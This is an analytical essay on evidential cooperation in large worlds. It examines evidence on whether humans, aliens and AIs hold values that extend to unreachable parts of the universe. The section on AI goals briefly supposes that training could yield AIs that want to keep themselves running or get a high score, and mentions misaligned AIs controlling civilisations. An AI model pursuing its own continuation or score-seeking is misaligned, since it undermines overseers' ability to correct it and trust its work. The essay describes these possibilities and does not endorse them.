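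Finnveden's 18% measures how far other civilisations share his values, once he has excluded those whose values are purely local. He does not estimate how many civilisations that excludes, and says it isn't clear how to count them. There is only indirect evidence about how common universe-wide values are, and most of it comes from humans.

### Human concern for distant strangers

Most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, yet give only small amounts to charity. Oesterheld takes this contrast from the philosopher Peter Singer and adds that donors usually prefer local causes, even though their money would do more good in poorer countries.

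This shows that concern weakens with distance, which is compatible with universe-wide values as long as concern keeps growing with the number of strangers. We can't tell from small donations whether it does. Oesterheld cites research finding that a single identifiable victim moves people more than large numbers do, which suggests that concern may level off. But he also cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley that found this effect to be small.

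Newer surveys cover many more people. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked nationally representative samples totaling 64,000 people in 60 countries how they would divide hypothetical sums of money. They found large differences within and between countries, which almost entirely reflected people's moral views about how to treat different kinds of relationships.

Such tasks can mislead, as Boyer Kassem and Duchene argue in *How to properly measure moral universalism*. Someone dividing money with a stranger abroad may imagine someone from a country about as rich as her own, or may adjust the split because money buys more in some places than in others. In either case, her answer is poor evidence of how far her concern extends.

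Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, asked Americans about a wider range of targets. They used a nationally representative sample of 1,000 people, four online samples totalling 3,201, and a new sample of 899. Participants rated their moral concern from zero to three for targets such as relatives, people of other religions and, in the online samples, coral reefs and supercomputers. Both liberals and conservatives gave their highest ratings to those closest to them, according to Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*. In the national sample, people who rated human outgroups highly also tended to rate their relatives highly.

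The 899 participants in the new sample also had to divide 100 points of moral concern among categories that included future generations. Close relationships still received the most points. Liberals gave more points than conservatives to future generations and plants, and slightly fewer to family and friends. The political differences were modest, often accounting for one to three per cent of the variation in answers.

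Concern for future generations is probably the closest of these attitudes to concern for distant civilisations, since respondents will mostly never meet the people concerned. However, we can affect future generations, and many of us think of them as our descendants, so a person could care a great deal about them and not at all about a civilisation that no signal from Earth will ever reach. People also differ in the order in which their concern widens. Kirkland (2022) notes that some people value human outgroups more than animals and ecosystems, while others do the reverse.

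A more direct test would ask people what they would give up on Earth for beings nobody here could ever reach, and whether they would give up more if there were more such beings. People still might not spend real money or time the way their answers suggest, a limitation Law's team acknowledges about its own ratings.

### From the future to other worlds

Oesterheld found almost no research on how people care about alien civilisations, so he turned to construal level theory, a psychological theory that says people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. Something can be distant in space, in time, socially, or by being unlikely. If all these kinds of distance affect thought in the same way, then we can learn something about how people would care about distant worlds from studies of how they care about the distant future.

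He relies mainly on a study by Bain and colleagues (2013), who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after a change such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws or far more atheists. Participants judged how caring, moral and competent people would be, what they would value, how developed society would be, and how much it would suffer from problems such as crime and poverty. Participants tended to support the change today if they thought it would make people more caring and moral. None of the other judgments reliably predicted their support.

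Oesterheld treats the result as tentative. Bain and colleagues didn't ask about overall welfare, so participants may have valued a caring society because they expected its members to be better off. People also disagree about what being caring and moral involves. The study has limited bearing on the local-values objection, because many participants could expect to be alive in 2050, or to have children who would be. Their answers about a society they can influence don't show that they want anything from societies they can't.

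The theory that connects the two cases has also done poorly in testing. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Participants chose whether to describe actions by their purpose or by their concrete steps, and each action was near or distant in one of four ways. The theory predicts that people will favour purposes more when an action is distant.

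| Kind of distance | Effect in the original study (standard deviations) | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | no direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 |

The social effect contradicted the theory, but it disappeared when Calderon and colleagues accounted for some abstract descriptions sounding more positive or negative than the concrete ones.

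Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the samples included many inattentive participants and non-native speakers of the study's language, and that some manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. Their reanalysis of some of the data and a new study both showed an effect of distance in time.

Even if they are right about time, Oesterheld's inference from the future to remote regions of space also requires different kinds of distance to work alike. The replication measured abstraction, not concern, so it doesn't show that people are indifferent to distant worlds. But it weakens the case for treating what people want for the future as evidence of what they want for places they can never affect.

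### What evolution favours

Natural selection gives little reason to expect creatures to care about places they can't reach. Genes that lead a creature to look after itself and its relatives tend to spread, because relatives carry many of the same genes. Loyalty to a small group can also help a creature's genes spread, since members protect one another and share food. Oesterheld considers whether selection could work across the multiverse, favouring creatures that help similar reasoners elsewhere. He accepts this in principle, but suspects that almost no creature with human abilities or less can benefit any genomes outside its own environment.

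Evolution would hardly have selected against concern for distant beings either. Concern that a creature can't act on has almost no effect on its reproduction, so it could persist as a by-product of other traits. Oesterheld regards human altruism as genuine even though it evolved because it helped people pass on their genes. A creature that evolved to sympathise with its neighbours may come to sympathise with anyone it can imagine. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who could return a favour. They might still limit this concern to agents they deal with.

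Culture can lead people to care about more distant others. Oesterheld quotes the psychologists Trope and Liberman, who describe human history as an expansion of horizons in which people traveled farther, planned further ahead and formed larger groups, from families up to global institutions. But much of this expansion brought people into contact with those they came to care about. Cappelen and colleagues report patterns consistent with economic incentives and democracy partly shaping how far altruism extends. If concern usually grows this way, it may not extend beyond the region where trade and shared institutions are possible.

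Reflection might extend moral concern further, since someone who decides that distance makes no moral difference on Earth may find no good reason to stop at the edge of the observable universe. But Oesterheld warns that the result can depend on the order in which a person meets the arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found such order effects even in philosophers' judgments about thought experiments. Some agents may also reject any account of their "ideal" values that treats near and far alike.

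He warns against assuming that others would agree with us if they thought harder. His example is a mother who reasons that everyone would put her son first if they spent enough time with him. A supporter of ECL who needs many partners could easily make the same mistake by assuming that everyone with local values would adopt universe-wide ones on reflection.

Some humans hold universe-wide values, so evolution can produce them. Finnveden counts this as a reason to take such values seriously in aliens. But we can infer little from one species about how often this happens, and ours isn't a random sample, because people who ask how many civilisations care about the whole universe will nearly always belong to one where somebody does.

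### Does expansion select for wider concern?

Civilisations that spread through space will control more resources than those that stay at home. If some values encourage expansion more than others, those who hold them should have a disproportionate share of power. Selection for these values could happen between civilisations, as they compete for territory, and within each one, as its most expansionist members gain control of more resources. Selection would be weaker if a civilisation fixed its values permanently before the competition had gone far.

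It would also be weaker if very different values led civilisations to take the same first step. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a civilisation that wants to create happy lives may expand nearly as fast as one that values expansion for its own sake, and decide later how to use the territory.

This kind of selection probably does work against some local values. A species that cares only about its home planet has little reason to settle other stars, except for safety or raw materials. Values that a few worlds could fully satisfy should become less common relative to values for which more worlds are always better.

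Wanting more reachable space doesn't imply caring about unreachable space. Two civilisations could both want as many happy worlds as possible, with one counting happy worlds anywhere in existence and the other counting only those within its own reach. Unless ECL or something like it affects their decisions, they will behave the same way, settling every star they can and filling it with happy worlds. Competition for territory can't favour one over the other, because they differ only in how they value places where neither can act.

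ECL could make them behave differently. The first civilisation might devote some of its territory to other values, in the hope that distant agents are doing the same, while the second would use all of its territory for its own projects. If this slowed the first civilisation's growth, expansion would slightly favour the second. The disadvantage might be small, though, because the first civilisation could wait until the competition was over before cooperating. Expansion therefore favours concern that keeps growing with the amount of good at stake, but it does not extend that concern beyond an agent's reach.

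### The scope of AI goals

AIs may hold a large share of the power in the universe. An AI with the values its makers intended adds no new values, so Finnveden groups it with the species that built it. He counts misaligned AIs separately and estimates that they control roughly as many civilisations as evolved species and their aligned AIs do. He cautions that these misaligned AIs "might not have universe-wide values".

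One reason to expect AIs to have universe-wide values is that goals need not be tied to a place. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible wants them everywhere unless its goal is limited to a particular region. Oesterheld holds that AIs can have any goal in principle, and an AI needn't inherit the attachment to kin and group that evolution gives to animals. If simpler goals are more likely to arise, goals without a spatial limit may be common among AIs that care about the state of the world.

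Training doesn't clearly support this, however, because trainers can reward an AI only for results they can observe. An AI that wants paperclips everywhere and one that wants them only where its own actions have effects would behave the same way in training and earn the same rewards. Training therefore doesn't select between goals that differ only in what they imply for unreachable places, and neither does competition for territory.

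Training may also produce AIs that don't care much about the wider world. An AI might want to finish its assigned task, get a high score or keep itself running. These goals are local, as egoistic ones are. The number of potential AI partners therefore depends on how many AIs have goals about the state of the world and how much of the universe those goals cover.

Oesterheld also mentions whole-brain emulations, which are software copies of biological brains. They would start with the values of the evolved creatures they were copied from, whether or not those values were local. He predicts that they would be more willing than those creatures to adopt non-causal decision theories. This might make them more likely to accept the reasoning behind ECL without making them care about more of the universe.

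### Who takes up the reasoning

The agents who matter most reason in something like this way, and they may not be typical of their species. When Hofstadter tried a version of his game on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. At least one of the six cooperated because he didn't want to go on record as a defector. Oesterheld concludes that people who take such reasoning seriously probably don't correlate strongly with the average person.

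Accepting the decision theory is not in itself a sign of wide moral concern. Oesterheld checked Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers for views that correlate with taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. The strongest correlations were about 0.15, and the correlation with answers to the trolley problem was too weak for him to report.

Oesterheld found a clearer pattern in surveys of effective altruists and users of the rationality forum LessWrong. In LessWrong's 2012 and 2013 surveys, about ten times as many people would take one box as would take two. Members of these communities are often consequentialists, and they show more concern for animals than most people in Western countries do. He also expects ECL to appeal to people who think of goals as utility functions, since they can more easily see that an agent might have preferences about distant parts of the multiverse.

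But Oesterheld warns that these people may be unrepresentative because they came to the idea early. Computer users in 1970, for example, had unusual skills and interests, and ordinary people soon outnumbered them. If ECL became popular on Earth or elsewhere, the average person who accepted it might be much more like the average member of their species. However, Oesterheld thinks the idea is very unlikely to spread as widely as computers.

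This warning matters less for the scope of people's values than for other features of them. Later adopters might be more conservative, less interested in animals or less fond of thought experiments, but they would still need some concern for distant places, because without it ECL would give them no reason to act differently. Wider adoption could therefore bring in people who care only weakly about distant places, but hardly anyone who doesn't care at all. This filter makes universe-wide values more common among cooperators than among agents in general. It doesn't add partners, though, so we can't infer from it whether enough of them have values different from our own.

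### What uncertainty about others' values permits

Some critics have told Oesterheld that we will never know enough about how common other value systems are to act on them, so we should promote only our own. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. Someone from a planet where everybody shared her values might be justified in giving little weight to any particular alternative. But people on Earth care about many different things, and we have no reason to assume in advance that our own values are more common in the universe than others that are equally common here.

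This answer works less well for scope, where a person's own values do have a special position. Someone considering ECL because she cares about the whole universe knows that her own values are universe-wide and can expect the same of agents who share them, but she doesn't know this about anyone else. The variety of human values doesn't help if most of the other values are local, because the compromise utility function gains nothing from a value system that no distant agent can serve.

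Oesterheld's reply is stronger where he notes that some ways of cooperating require no present knowledge of other agents' values, such as ensuring that future superintelligent AIs will engage in evidential cooperation. Those AIs could investigate what other agents care about and how far their concerns extend, and adjust their plans if they found few suitable partners.

There is also some direct evidence that universe-wide values differ among people on Earth. Finnveden notes that some people focused on good futures and some focused on preventing suffering have thought about ECL in similar ways, which he thinks makes the case for cooperation between them more robust. But they are all human and come from a small intellectual community whose members have read many of the same arguments.
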